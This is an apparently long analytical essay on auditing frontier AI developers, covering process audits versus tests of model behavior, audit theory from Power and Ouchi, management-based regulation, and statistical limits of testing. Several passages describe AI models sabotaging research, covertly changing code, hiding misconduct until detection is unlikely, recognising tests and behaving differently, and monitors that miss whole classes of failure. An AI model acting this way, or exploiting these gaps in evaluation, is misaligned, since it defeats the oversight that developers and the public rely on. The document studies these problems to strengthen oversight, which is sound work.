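# Auditing process instead of properties when AI system behavior cannot be directly verified

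## Three things an audit can check: process, properties and outcomes

A process audit checks whether an organization has, documents and follows its own procedures. It does not check whether the procedures work. An auditor can confirm, without testing the milk, that a dairy logs the temperature of its tanks every hour and that a supervisor initials the log. Many industries rely on process audits, and the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models are starting to undergo them. These companies publish plans for keeping their models from causing catastrophes, and outsiders check whether the companies follow those plans.

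Anyone can have milk tested in a laboratory. People most want to know an AI model's disposition, meaning how it tends to act across situations, including untested ones, but no equally good test for that exists. Testers can sample a model's behavior in some situations and infer how it will act in others. Where that inference is weak, records of how the developer worked may be the strongest evidence an auditor can get, although they are direct evidence only about the developer.

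### What an audit consists of

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. In a financial audit, for example, a company claims that its annual accounts show its finances fairly. The criteria are accounting rules, and the evidence is invoices and bank confirmations. A firm with no stake in the result checks the accounts and writes an opinion.

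Audit criteria can come from a law or a published standard, but ISO also lets auditors use policies that the organization wrote for itself. An audit based on such a policy has the same gaps as the policy. Audits also differ in how independent the auditor is. In a first-party audit, an organization checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer checks it, and in a third-party audit, an outside body such as a certification firm or a regulator does.

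The opinion gives its readers assurance, meaning added confidence in a claim that somebody else is responsible for. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* sets out two grades of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as that "the entity has complied, in all material respects", with a particular law. ("Material" means large enough to change a reader's decision.) For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only having found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. Neither grade is a guarantee, because auditors test samples and the evidence available to them is usually persuasive rather than conclusive.

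Some of the detailed rules in that framework matter a good deal for AI. Vague descriptions of expectations do not count as suitable criteria. An auditor may not issue a clean opinion if the client withholds evidence the auditor needs. An opinion on a process ordinarily covers only the period the auditor examined, not whether the process will keep working afterwards.

The framework also lets auditors check very different things, such as a company's financial position, the capacity of a building, the effectiveness of an internal control, or compliance with a regulation. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "audit" alone what the auditor checked. Accountants have long faced what they call the expectations gap, the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job auditors take on.

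### One claim, checked three ways

Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not sabotage the developer's work. This claim matters in practice because AI companies have their models write code and help with research, including research on making later models safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the risk in a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. A model with that much access might manipulate decisions or plant security flaws, either because it has a persistent dangerous goal or because it makes a more innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting. The company rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

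In a process audit of the claim, the auditor starts from the developer's written procedures, which might require sabotage tests before every release and a senior manager's signature on the results. The auditor asks for the test records, checks that they cover the released version and that the signature predates the release, and may interview the people who ran the tests. If these checks pass, the auditor can conclude, without having used the model, that the developer followed its procedure during the period in question.

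A property test checks the model itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers put four now older models (three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5) in the role of research assistant inside an AI company. Another model played the user and simulated the software tools' replies, so no real research was at stake. The tasks gave the assistant chances to do poor work on purpose, for example while preparing training data meant to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers varied the goal of the research, the method, whether the model under study was the assistant itself or another model, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. An automated grader flagged some transcripts as possible sabotage. People read a subset of the flagged transcripts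 and judged every one they read a false alarm.

That result is evidence about the models themselves, which signed forms cannot provide. A clean result carries weight partly because similar simulations can reveal misconduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated high-stakes work in which frontier models covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud. Still, the clean result does not fully support the claim. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection, or might wait for a trigger that the scenarios lacked. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test, can also change how it behaves. When allowed to reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and the pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

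Outcome feedback on the same claim comes from using the model. After the model has worked inside the company for six months, staff can look for security holes that trace back to its code, or for experiments that went wrong for unexplained reasons. One confirmed case of sabotage would refute the claim. Finding none gives the claim only limited support, because competent sabotage looks like bad luck or an ordinary bug. The feedback also arrives late, after the model has already had the opportunity to do damage.

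Auditors can also use outcomes to check whether they are examining the right risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log, and found that the list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm.

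### A rule for telling the checks apart

A developer could fully pass any available check even if its model were dangerous, so we sort checks by what would have to go wrong for that to happen.

A process audit can miss a danger even when the auditors and the developer are honest, on time, and competent by the procedure's standards, because the procedure may not cover that danger. A property test can miss one when the model acts differently because it recognizes the test, or when the testers never try the situation that matters. Outcome feedback can miss one when the harm has not happened yet, or when it has happened but nobody has noticed it or traced it to the model.

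| Check | How a dangerous model could get through | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Records show that staff ran the sabotage tests and a manager signed the results before release | The tests were too weak to find the problem | Process audit |
| A written policy requires an automated filter on dangerous requests | The filter has a hole in it | Process audit |
| Testers send dangerous requests through the live product | They miss the wording that gets past the filter, or the company changes the filter a month later | Property test |
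| Testers give the model simulated research tasks with openings for sabotage | The model recognizes the simulation, or real work offers openings that the simulation lacked | Property test |
| A year of internal use yields no report of sabotage | No good opening has come up yet, or nobody noticed | Outcome feedback |

The two rows about filters are there because safeguards are easy to misclassify. Reading the policy that requires a filter and attacking the filter are different checks that can fail in different ways, though both can sound like process work because a filter is a "control". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, in the section on chemical and biological weapons. A check of the written policy could have found no problem throughout those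 months.

The rule also classifies a check by the question the auditor is trying to answer, whichever document the auditor uses. A file of test results can serve a process audit if the auditor only checks that it exists and has the right date. The same file can serve as evidence of the model's properties if the auditor reads the results, or reruns the tests, to find out how the model behaves.

### Frameworks, reports and two kinds of review

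Much of what outsiders can check about frontier AI is in documents that developers publish. A frontier AI framework is a company's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. A transparency report, published with a new model, describes the model and its intended uses and often summarizes the risk assessments. A risk report is the developer's argument, backed by evidence, about how dangerous its current models are.

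Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future obligations under the company's own framework. They concluded that the risk from misaligned autonomous action was very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Risk reports tend to mix different kinds of evidence. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the argument about sabotage starts with expectations based on earlier models and training incentives, then turns to tests of the models' alignment. A reader who wants to know how much the conclusion rests on observed behavior has to examine each claim separately.

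*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an outsider can review a company's safety framework. In a compliance review, an independent party assesses whether the company follows its own framework. In an adequacy review, the reviewer assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is enough for the risks its models pose. A company can pass one review and fail the other. It might fully comply with a weak framework, or breach a strict one without affecting anyone's safety, for example by filing a report a week late.

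To make compliance checkable, Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company might translate its framework into a list of controls and let the reviewer mark a sample of them yes or no. Their mock example concerns a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The objective is that the safety case stays accurate after the model's release. The controls are:

- two named staff members who monitor the safety case
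- an escalation protocol for incidents
- a system for sorting user feedback
- a quarterly review of the threats
- a check-in meeting after each release

These are sensible steps, and a reviewer can verify each one in an afternoon, but the safety case could still be wrong even if the reviewer confirmed all five.

Homewood and colleagues warn that a compliance review can become box-ticking when the commitments it checks are vague. They quote a line from Anthropic's framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a commitment that no conduct could breach. They recommend firmer commitments that specify which conditions trigger which actions.

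A compliance review is therefore usually a process audit, but it does not have to be. If a framework included a promise that no released model would assist with a particular class of attack, a reviewer would have to test the model to check compliance. Homewood and colleagues list technical evidence, including the reviewer's own tests of models, among the sources a reviewer could use, and rate it as giving the most assurance. Their "minimalist" version of a review uses only sources such as organization charts and board minutes.

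An adequacy review has to go further, because it concerns the danger itself. The closest example so far may be METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to the unredacted text, but it reviewed the argument about one model, while an adequacy review would cover the whole framework.

### Whether the easier check is crowding out the harder one

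In the 1990s the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors who cannot observe results check an organization's system of control instead. Frontier AI seems a strong candidate for the same approach because dispositions are hard to test, procedures leave records, and laws in California, New York and Illinois now impose duties tied to developers' published frameworks. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Brundage and colleagues favor auditing but worry that it could decline into a "checkbox exercise". They also observe that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, examine what is easiest to inspect instead of what is most relevant to the risk.

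Process audits are useful even when a model's properties can be tested. Brundage and colleagues make a good case that tests of a model can mislead on their own. A company runs many models at once, some of them only in-house, and a test of its best-known product doesn't show how the others behave. A result can also become obsolete when the company gives an unchanged model a new tool or loosens a filter. An auditor has to examine the process to establish which version the testers had, what has changed since, and whether the people who wrote the test report had reasons to slant it. A property test is much less useful without that information.

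The question is whether oversight of frontier AI is coming to rely mainly on process audits because properties are hard to check, and whether that matters. It would matter little if developers that follow their procedures reliably ended up with safe models. If following procedures only weakly predicts safety, people could come to treat a clean opinion on procedure as a finding that the model is safe, even though no one had checked whether it was.

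## Why auditors turn to systems of control, and when that is reasonable

In the 1980s and 1990s British governments handed much of the day-to-day running of schools, hospitals and other public services to self-managing bodies. Ministers still had to answer for the money and wanted to know what it was buying. Michael Power, of the London School of Economics, noticed that they often turned to some kind of audit. Financial audits were centuries old, but people had also begun to talk about medical, environmental, data and value-for-money audits.

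Power described the trend in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, and reconsidered it in a 2000 article subtitled "Second Thoughts". In his fullest account, *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997), he argued that people were asking more of audits than audits could deliver, and that audits often harmed organizations by imposing their own values.

### Power's argument

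People who pay for a service or depend on it want to know whether the work is good, and an outside auditor usually can't see that. An auditor who spends a week in a hospital will watch few operations, may not know a good one from a mediocre one, and will leave before most patients recover or relapse. Financial auditors faced the same difficulty earlier, when companies grew too large for anyone to check every transaction, and they learned to rely on samples and on each company's internal controls.

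The organization writes down objectives, chooses measures of progress, monitors them, and reports the results to managers, who are supposed to correct whatever has gone wrong. Power's template for this was the quality standard ISO 9000. A hospital might set out to reduce infections after surgery, count them every month, and have a committee discuss the count.

The auditor then checks whether the hospital has an objective, whether somebody counts the infections, and whether the minutes show that the committee met and that someone followed up on its decisions. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) quotes a 1994 essay in which Power described auditors as inspecting "the auditee's own system for self-monitoring" instead of the work as it happened. Power called this the control of control.

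Auditors like this approach partly because it doesn't require medical training. They can confirm that a committee met, and can use nearly the same method the following week in a school or a chemical plant. Evidence about the surgery itself would be messy because some patients were sicker than others to begin with. Surgeons also disagree about technique, so the auditor would have to take a side. Checking the loop avoids these problems and costs much less. Auditors also take on less blame if the surgery turns out to be bad, because they vouched only for the hospital's oversight of it.

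British universities in the 1990s went through both kinds of check at once. The Higher Education Quality Council, which the universities owned, audited how each university assured the quality of its teaching. Assessors working for the public funding councils visited departments and sat in on classes. A university could do well in the audit, which examined its committees and review procedures, even if the assessors thought its lectures were poor.

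In Power's view, the control of control gives readers comfort more than criticism. Readers of an opinion in standard wording learn that somebody has looked, but they learn too little about the work to argue with it. Power even thought that the expectations gap between the public and its auditors could suit the parties involved. In the 1994 essay, as Maltby reports it, auditors collect fees that match the public's high expectations, and regulators appear to be supervising.

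If audit opinions contain too little information, one remedy is for auditors to grade their concerns on a scale in their official reports. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended this in its inquiry into the banking crisis, to which Power gave evidence. According to LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, a case study of his influence, the committee named him when it made the recommendation.

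### Making work auditable

Power's most useful idea for AI is probably auditability. Work is auditable when it leaves records that an outsider can compare with some agreed measure. Little work does so naturally. A good teacher may notice that a student has stopped following and change the explanation without leaving any record of it. Before anyone can audit teaching, the school has to produce lesson plans, questionnaires and test scores, and agree that these represent teaching well enough. Power argued that auditors and the organizations they audit do a lot of this preparation together, so they settle what will count as performance before the audit starts.

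The choice tends to favor whatever is easy to record. British value-for-money audits, for example, were supposed to make public bodies attend to outcomes and to whether policies worked. According to LSE's summary of Power's findings, organizations instead focused on measurable outputs and cost efficiency. Power later made the same complaint about corporate risk management, where companies concentrated on risks that were easy to audit and neglected difficult or complex ones. Companies also assessed their risks in isolation and ignored those that came from their connections with other companies, a mistake that looked much worse after the 2008 financial crisis.

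Power expected audits of this kind to lead to one of two extremes, with most real organizations somewhere in between. In "decoupling", the organization sets up an office to produce documents for the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. The audit becomes a ritual that costs money and gives outsiders unjustified comfort without changing the work. In "colonization", people change the work itself so that it audits well. Times Higher Education's *In checking, we trust*, a review of the book, gives the example of universities, where audit had encouraged research that no one wanted.

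Decoupling and colonization could both happen at an AI company. Under decoupling, a compliance team would keep the safety framework's paperwork in order while the people training the models rarely thought about it. Under colonization, safety researchers would drift from slow, open-ended investigations of odd behavior toward tests that finish on schedule and give a clear pass or fail. Colonization seems more worrying for safety because it uses up the time of the people best able to find a problem.

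A minister who does not trust a hospital's managers can appoint an auditor, but then has to trust the auditor. If an inspector checks the auditor's work, the minister has to trust the inspector. Power called this a regress of mistrust. More layers of checking do not end it. It stops when people decide to trust someone, and they may have no better evidence about that person than they had about the managers.

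In *The Audit Explosion*, Power contrasted the prevailing style of audit, which relied on outside experts, numbers and checks after the event, with a style that relied on local knowledge, several kinds of measure, and discussion among people who do the work. He did not propose abolishing checks. He wanted more of the second style, though he did not show that it would catch more failures.

### What the critics disputed

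Other accounting researchers thought that Power had lumped too many things together. Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000), in *In Search of the Audit Society*, complained that hardly anyone had gathered evidence on what the audit society consisted of. They interviewed auditors, inspectors and the people under review in health care, the police and schools, and concluded that audit was only one part of a wider "performance measurement society" that also included inspection and self-assessment. School inspectors, for example, watch lessons, so if much of the growth was in inspection, a good part of it went into looking at the work itself, which is the opposite of what Power described. Bowerman and colleagues still found public-sector audit an increasingly questionable function and doubted that it did much to improve services.

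In *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, Humphrey and Owen (2000) questioned Power's account of why audits had multiplied, his definition of audit, and his use of "auditability". They also considered whether audits could do more good than he generally allowed.

Power wrote in the 1994 essay that what audits "really" are matters less than how people use the idea. Maltby objects that this lets anything called an audit count as evidence, and gives the example of a Scottish school project in which children aged 10 to 12 carry out a "health audit" of their snacks and lunches. The objection is fair, because a claim about all audits is hard to test if nobody has to say which activities are audits.

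She also disputes Power's history, in which audit began with company finances and then spread to the public sector. England's medieval Exchequer was auditing public money by the twelfth century, long before companies had shareholders. Audit also didn't always start from distrust. In the cotton companies of nineteenth-century Oldham, ordinary shareholders did the auditing, local newspapers published the accounts, and investors relied heavily on them. Later, larger shareholders bought out the small ones and preferred inside knowledge and financial controls to audits. Power's account does little to explain a public that asks for audits and gets something useful from them.

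Maltby's best example of such a use is a 1997 Ernst & Young audit, commissioned and paid for by Nike, that disclosed lethal dangers to workers in Vietnam. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an audit can provide more than comfort even when the audited company pays for it.

She cites a comparison of public-sector management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, which found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and, if anything, had shrunk. They called the thesis of an audit explosion a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the result to be explained. For example, a researcher who studies only hospitals where audits became an empty ritual cannot learn how often that happens. The researcher would also have to study hospitals where audits uncovered a dangerous surgeon, or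 where little changed.

Maltby ends by questioning the motives of people who complain about audits. They are mostly doctors, academics and senior officials, and she hears in their complaints "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". Resentful experts can still be right, so this doesn't refute Power, but it is a reason to be careful about applying his argument to AI companies, whose researchers are also experts and might also prefer to be trusted rather than audited.

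Power later accepted much of the criticism. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) addresses three weaknesses that critics had raised: he had concentrated on the UK, tended to sample on the dependent variable, and offered no theory of the mechanism that sustains the effects of audit. He responds with a model he published in 2021, which treats the making of audit trails, the records that let a later checker reconstruct what somebody did, as a process that shapes the organization. This shifts the argument from society at large to something researchers could observe in a single office.

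*Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022) considers how digital records and surveillance are blurring the boundary between accounting and security. The auditor Power originally described could not watch the work, whereas an auditor of an AI company could in principle read logs of nearly everything its models and engineers did. The difficulty would be deciding what in the logs matters.

Given critics' objections, Power's claim about the spread of audit looks weak, at least outside Britain. His explanation of why auditors who can't judge the work would check the system of control instead does not depend on that claim, since they would be tempted to do so however many audits a country had. But Power never measured how often this "control of control" fails, so *The Audit Society* is not evidence that it usually does.

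### When checking behavior is the sensible choice

Organization theorists had already asked when a manager should check how people work and when to check what they produce, and some of their answers are much more favorable to process audits. William Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) bases the choice on whether anyone can measure the result and whether anyone understands how the work produces it. It gives an example for each combination of these conditions.

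| | The result is measurable | The result is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **People understand how the work produces the result** | Check behavior or results (the Apollo moon program) | Check behavior (a tin can factory) |
| **People do not understand it well** | Check results (a women's fashion boutique) | Rely on choosing and socializing the right people (a research laboratory) |

Process audits suit a tin can factory because the steps that make a sound can are completely known. A supervisor who sees the workers and machines perform those steps correctly can be confident about the cans without inspecting any. In a boutique, it makes more sense to judge fashion buyers by their sales figures, because nobody can write down what makes a good buyer.

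Neither check works well in a research laboratory, because results may take years and no list of correct steps leads to a discovery. Ouchi thought that organizations in this position fall back on what he called clan control. They select people carefully, train them for a long time, and count on shared values to keep them working toward the right goal when no one can tell from the outside whether they are. He associated this form of control with ritual and ceremony but, unlike Power, did not mean that as a complaint.

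Ouchi was writing about employees, but his table applies fairly well to AI companies. A model's disposition is hard to measure. Checking procedures is the right response when measurement is the only difficulty, as it is for tin cans, but developers also have an incomplete understanding of how training produces a disposition. No list of steps reliably yields a model that will not sabotage research, so checking that staff followed the steps gives much weaker grounds for confidence than it does in the factory. This puts AI companies in the same category as the research laboratory in Ouchi's scheme, where control depends on who the staff are and what they care about.

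But people understand quite well how some of an AI company's safeguards produce their results. Staff can compare digital fingerprints of two files to make sure that testers examined the version the company later released. To keep outsiders from copying a model, they can limit who has access and log every use, although a determined attacker may still get around the limits. Auditing the process is about as reasonable for these safeguards as it is for Ouchi's supervisor to watch the production line. A process audit may therefore be more reasonable for some parts of a safety framework than for others.

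James Q. Wilson made a related point about government in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He sorted agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's work and whether they can observe its results. He called an agency a procedural organization if its managers can observe the work but not the results. A peacetime army is one example, because officers can inspect equipment, training and drill in detail, but only a war would show whether it could win. The US workplace safety agency is another. Its managers know how many inspections their staff carry out and which rules the inspectors cite, but find it much harder to tell whether workers are healthier as a result.

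Managers of such agencies attend closely to procedure. Wilson's explanation was that a public agency can't easily let its staff use their own discretion when no one will be able to tell whether they used it well, or when the consequences are likely to be controversial. He did not blame laziness or the convenience of auditors. Rules at least allow the agency to defend what it did. But he thought staff whose methods are constantly watched may come to resent it, and may care more about following the rules than about the purpose behind them.

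An AI company's defenses against catastrophe are like a peacetime army's drills in that decisive evidence about whether they work would come from an event nobody wants. An army that skipped its drills because no one had proved that drills win wars would be making a foolish bet, and so would a developer that stopped testing for sabotage because none had occurred. But armies have fought wars and adjusted their drills based on what happened, while developers have little comparable experience of the rare disasters that their frameworks are meant to prevent.

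### Requiring companies to manage their own risks

Regulators face the same choice when they write rules for an industry. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) divides a company's activity into planning, acting and producing outputs, and notes that a rule can apply at any of these stages. A rule can require an action, such as installing a particular filter on a chimney, or limit an output, such as the amount of smoke. It can also require the company to plan, which means studying its own operations, identifying what could go wrong, writing procedures to prevent it, and checking that they work. The paper calls this last approach management-based regulation.

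They thought planning rules were best when companies differ too much for one prescription and the regulator can't readily measure what it cares about. Food safety was one of their cases. A cannery and a fish plant have different hazards, and an inspector can't test every package for every microbe. If the companies in an industry are all alike, the regulator can instead find out which filter works and require it everywhere. If the output is easy to measure, the regulator can set a limit and let each company find its own way to meet it.

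Under those conditions, Coglianese and Lazer argued, the company itself is the cheapest source of knowledge about its risks. Managers who have to look for hazards will find some they had missed, and may discover solutions that no regulator would have thought of. Employees may also be more willing to follow rules that their own company wrote, because the rules fit the work. But a company will plan seriously if the plan helps it as well as the public. Otherwise, it may write one that satisfies the inspector and then ignore it. Some of the US laws they studied, including one in Massachusetts on toxic chemicals, required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out.

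Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted that research on planning requirements tended to lag behind their use by governments and trade associations. They gave two American examples, Responsible Care, which is a program run by the chemical industry, and a section of the Clean Air Act.

In their 2025 article *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum extend the argument to AI. They use "guardrail" to mean a fixed rule that prescribes a design or a level of performance. They think such rules fit AI badly because AI systems and their uses are so varied and keep changing. A ban on using race as an input, for example, would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by postal code. Fixed performance tests work for narrow products such as AI-assisted car brakes, which can take the same test as any other brake. For a general-purpose model, the outputs that would worry a regulator may be too numerous,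 too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

They therefore propose that the law require developers to keep their systems on a "leash". A company would document its system's intended and current uses, identify possible failures and harms, and repeat a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. The law could also require particular practices, such as hiring people to attack the system during development, and could give regulators access to the company's records and training data. Companies whose systems had already caused trouble might have to monitor them more often or get a regulator's approval for their plans.

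One of their cases shows how this might catch a problem that a paperwork check would miss. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never reached a stable classification of her, and the human who was supposed to take over was distracted. Coglianese and Crum suggest that if the company had needed to show its plan to a regulator or an outside auditor, the reviewer might have called for more testing at night. This is a guess, which they qualify with "perhaps", and it assumes a reviewer who reads the plan and considers how the car would perform in the dark. A reviewer who only confirmed that the company had a test plan and had followed it would have found no problem.

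They share Power's worry. They warn that without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions" and produce the required plans in the most perfunctory way, and that some kind of auditing will be needed to prevent this. An auditor can prevent it only by judging whether the planning is any good, because a perfunctory plan would pass an audit that checked only whether the plan exists and the company followed it. Homewood and colleagues drew the same distinction for safety frameworks, between a compliance review and an adequacy review.

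### What happened when states required plans for toxic chemicals

The best evidence on how planning rules perform outside AI comes from pollution regulation. During the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The rules did not limit emissions or prescribe equipment. Because only some states had these rules, *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes over time at plants under the rules with changes at plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

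Bennear looked at how many pounds of toxic chemicals each plant released, what it did to prevent pollution, and how many chemicals it reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register. Counting the reported chemicals is useful because a plant that stops reporting one will look cleaner whether or not it is. Plants under the planning rules reduced their total releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to engage in source reduction, changing production so that it creates less toxic waste.

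The comparison has a weakness common to such studies, which is that states chose whether to adopt the rules. A state that was already becoming stricter about pollution might have seen larger reductions anyway. Following the same plants over time accounts for lasting differences between them, such as size or industry, but accounts less well for differences in how they were already changing. The comparison is still far better evidence than either side produced in the argument over Power's thesis, because it includes plants that did not face the rules and measures something other than the plans.

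The numbers are harder to interpret because they come from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper, points out that closer monitoring by a regulator could cause reported releases to fall or to rise. They fall if plants pollute less, and they rise if plants that had been understating their releases start to report them accurately. Which of these happens depends on whether the regulator can verify the reports.

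The pollution results may not apply directly to AI. Coglianese and Lazer meant management-based regulation for risks that outsiders can't easily measure, but Bennear's evidence rests on releases that plants were reporting to a public register. Her comparison shows what planning rules added when neighbors could look up what a factory released, so we can't tell from it what the rules would have done if nobody had measured emissions.

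The factories may also have had more to gain from planning than an AI company would. A manager who finds a way to use less solvent saves money. A developer that searches a new model for dangerous dispositions and finds one may have to delay a profitable release. Some discoveries would help the company too, since customers don't want a model that sabotages their code. But Coglianese and Lazer thought serious planning depended on an overlap between private and public interests, and that overlap looks less dependable for rare catastrophes that would mostly harm other people.

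Food safety provides the other main piece of evidence. Under hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a food company identifies the steps at which contamination could enter or survive, and monitors those steps. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Travis Minor and Matthew Parrett in which foodborne illness fell after such rules took effect. The study concerned the US rule for juice, which was not purely a planning rule because it also required processors to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe at least 100,000-fold. A company could choose its own method, and scientists could test in a laboratory whether it achieved that reduction. No one has yet specified an equivalent numerical target for a model's willingness to deceive its developer.

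### Better results or better records

Power and the supporters of management-based regulation both expect that requiring a company to document and check its own work will change that work. Power called the change colonization and expected it to favor whatever does well in an audit. Coglianese and Lazer thought the requirement could make managers find and fix hazards they would otherwise have ignored. Bennear's findings support Coglianese and Lazer for one kind of hazard, in factories whose results were publicly recorded.

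Suppose a developer adopts a rule that staff must test every new model for sabotage before release. If the supporters are right, the staff will get better at finding dangerous behavior, and the company will fix some problems it would otherwise have shipped. If Power is right, the staff will gradually settle on tests that finish on time and produce tidy records. The company's records would look much the same in both cases, with every test completed and signed off. An auditor would need evidence about the models themselves to tell which had happened. How much of that evidence is available depends on how far testers can establish a model's disposition.

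## How far a model's dispositions can be verified

An auditor visiting one of Power's hospitals could not ask a surgeon to repeat the same operation on the same patient a thousand times, but testers can do something close to that with an AI model. They can give identical copies the same task, change one detail, run it again, and keep everything the model writes. Outsiders can therefore observe how a model behaves in the situations they test, so the premise that they can't observe its properties is false if taken literally. They have to infer how it will behave in situations they did not try, and how well they can do that depends on which behavior worries them.

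### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a model fails each task with the same probability p, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no failures in n tasks can bound p by finding the value at which that result would have only a 5% chance, the usual threshold. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

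For 10,000 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A widely used model might carry out 100 million tasks, and at that rate it would fail 30,000 of them. The true number could be zero, but the tests don't rule out 30,000. To bound the rate at one in ten million, testers would need 30 million clean trials.

Frequent failures are much easier to find. A model that cheats in 5% of tasks has about a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 60 tasks.

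Engineers faced this problem long before AI. Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) covers programs, such as aircraft controls, that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a program meets this standard would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

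Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give it about an even chance of running that long again. By the same reasoning, a model that has completed 10,000 tasks without a failure has roughly one chance in 10,000 of completing the next 100 million without one. Evaluators usually know more about a model than its test record and could reasonably be more optimistic, but their extra confidence has to come from something other than the tests. Certifiers of aircraft software seek it partly by examining how the developers worked.

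AI testers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies at once. If a simulated task cost a dollar, 30 million of them would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. The number of trials is therefore, in principle, a smaller obstacle than the bound's assumptions that the tests resemble real use, that somebody notices every failure, and that the model stays the same.

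### Why the bound is weaker for AI

Small changes to a prompt can change what a model does. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) took 160 test cases built on dangerous requests from a published safety test and generated 20 versions of each that differed only in formatting, such as capital letters or punctuation. They tested 11 models. For most of them, the safety score varied by at least 5% across versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20%. These models were small even when the study appeared, so the size of the effect may not be the same in frontier models. But a tester who had used only one version could have reported a noticeably better or worse score without doing anything wrong.

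Stanovsky and colleagues compare testing a language model with crash-testing a car. Engineers can infer that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed, because they understand which physical quantities matter. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models, so a tester can't say that an untried prompt is less demanding than the ones the model has already handled safely.

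Repeating scenarios helps less than it appears to. A tester who runs 100 scenarios 100 times each has 10,000 trials but only 100 situations. If the worry is that an unusual situation will trigger bad behavior, n is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3%.

Testers also have to notice the failures, and since no team can read 30 million transcripts, they use another AI model to look for them. If that monitor catches half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, which is tolerable when the misses are random. A monitor that always misses one kind of failure, such as a subtle flaw in code, is much worse, because then no number of trials reveals anything about that kind. False alarms also add work, since a monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand would leave 30,000 for people to read.

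Testers also have limited time before the developer replaces the model. Anthropic released version 5 of its Claude Fable and Mythos models on June 9, 2026, version 5.1 on September 1, and version 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). To complete 30 million trials on version 5.1 before version 5.2 came out, testers would have had to run more than 430,000 a day. Some evidence carries over between closely related products. Anthropic tested the alignment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar, because the two share the same underlying model. That inference seems reasonable for dispositions but not for misuse, since Fable has extra safeguards against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity.

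An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness could undermine the bound more directly. If a model behaves differently whenever it suspects a test, testers are not sampling its ordinary behavior, and running more tests of the same kind will not fix that.

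Developers publish measurements of evaluation awareness in system cards, which report a new model's test results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. In the Claude Mythos 5 card, from the same month, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". A tester who only reads transcripts will therefore undercount evaluation awareness.

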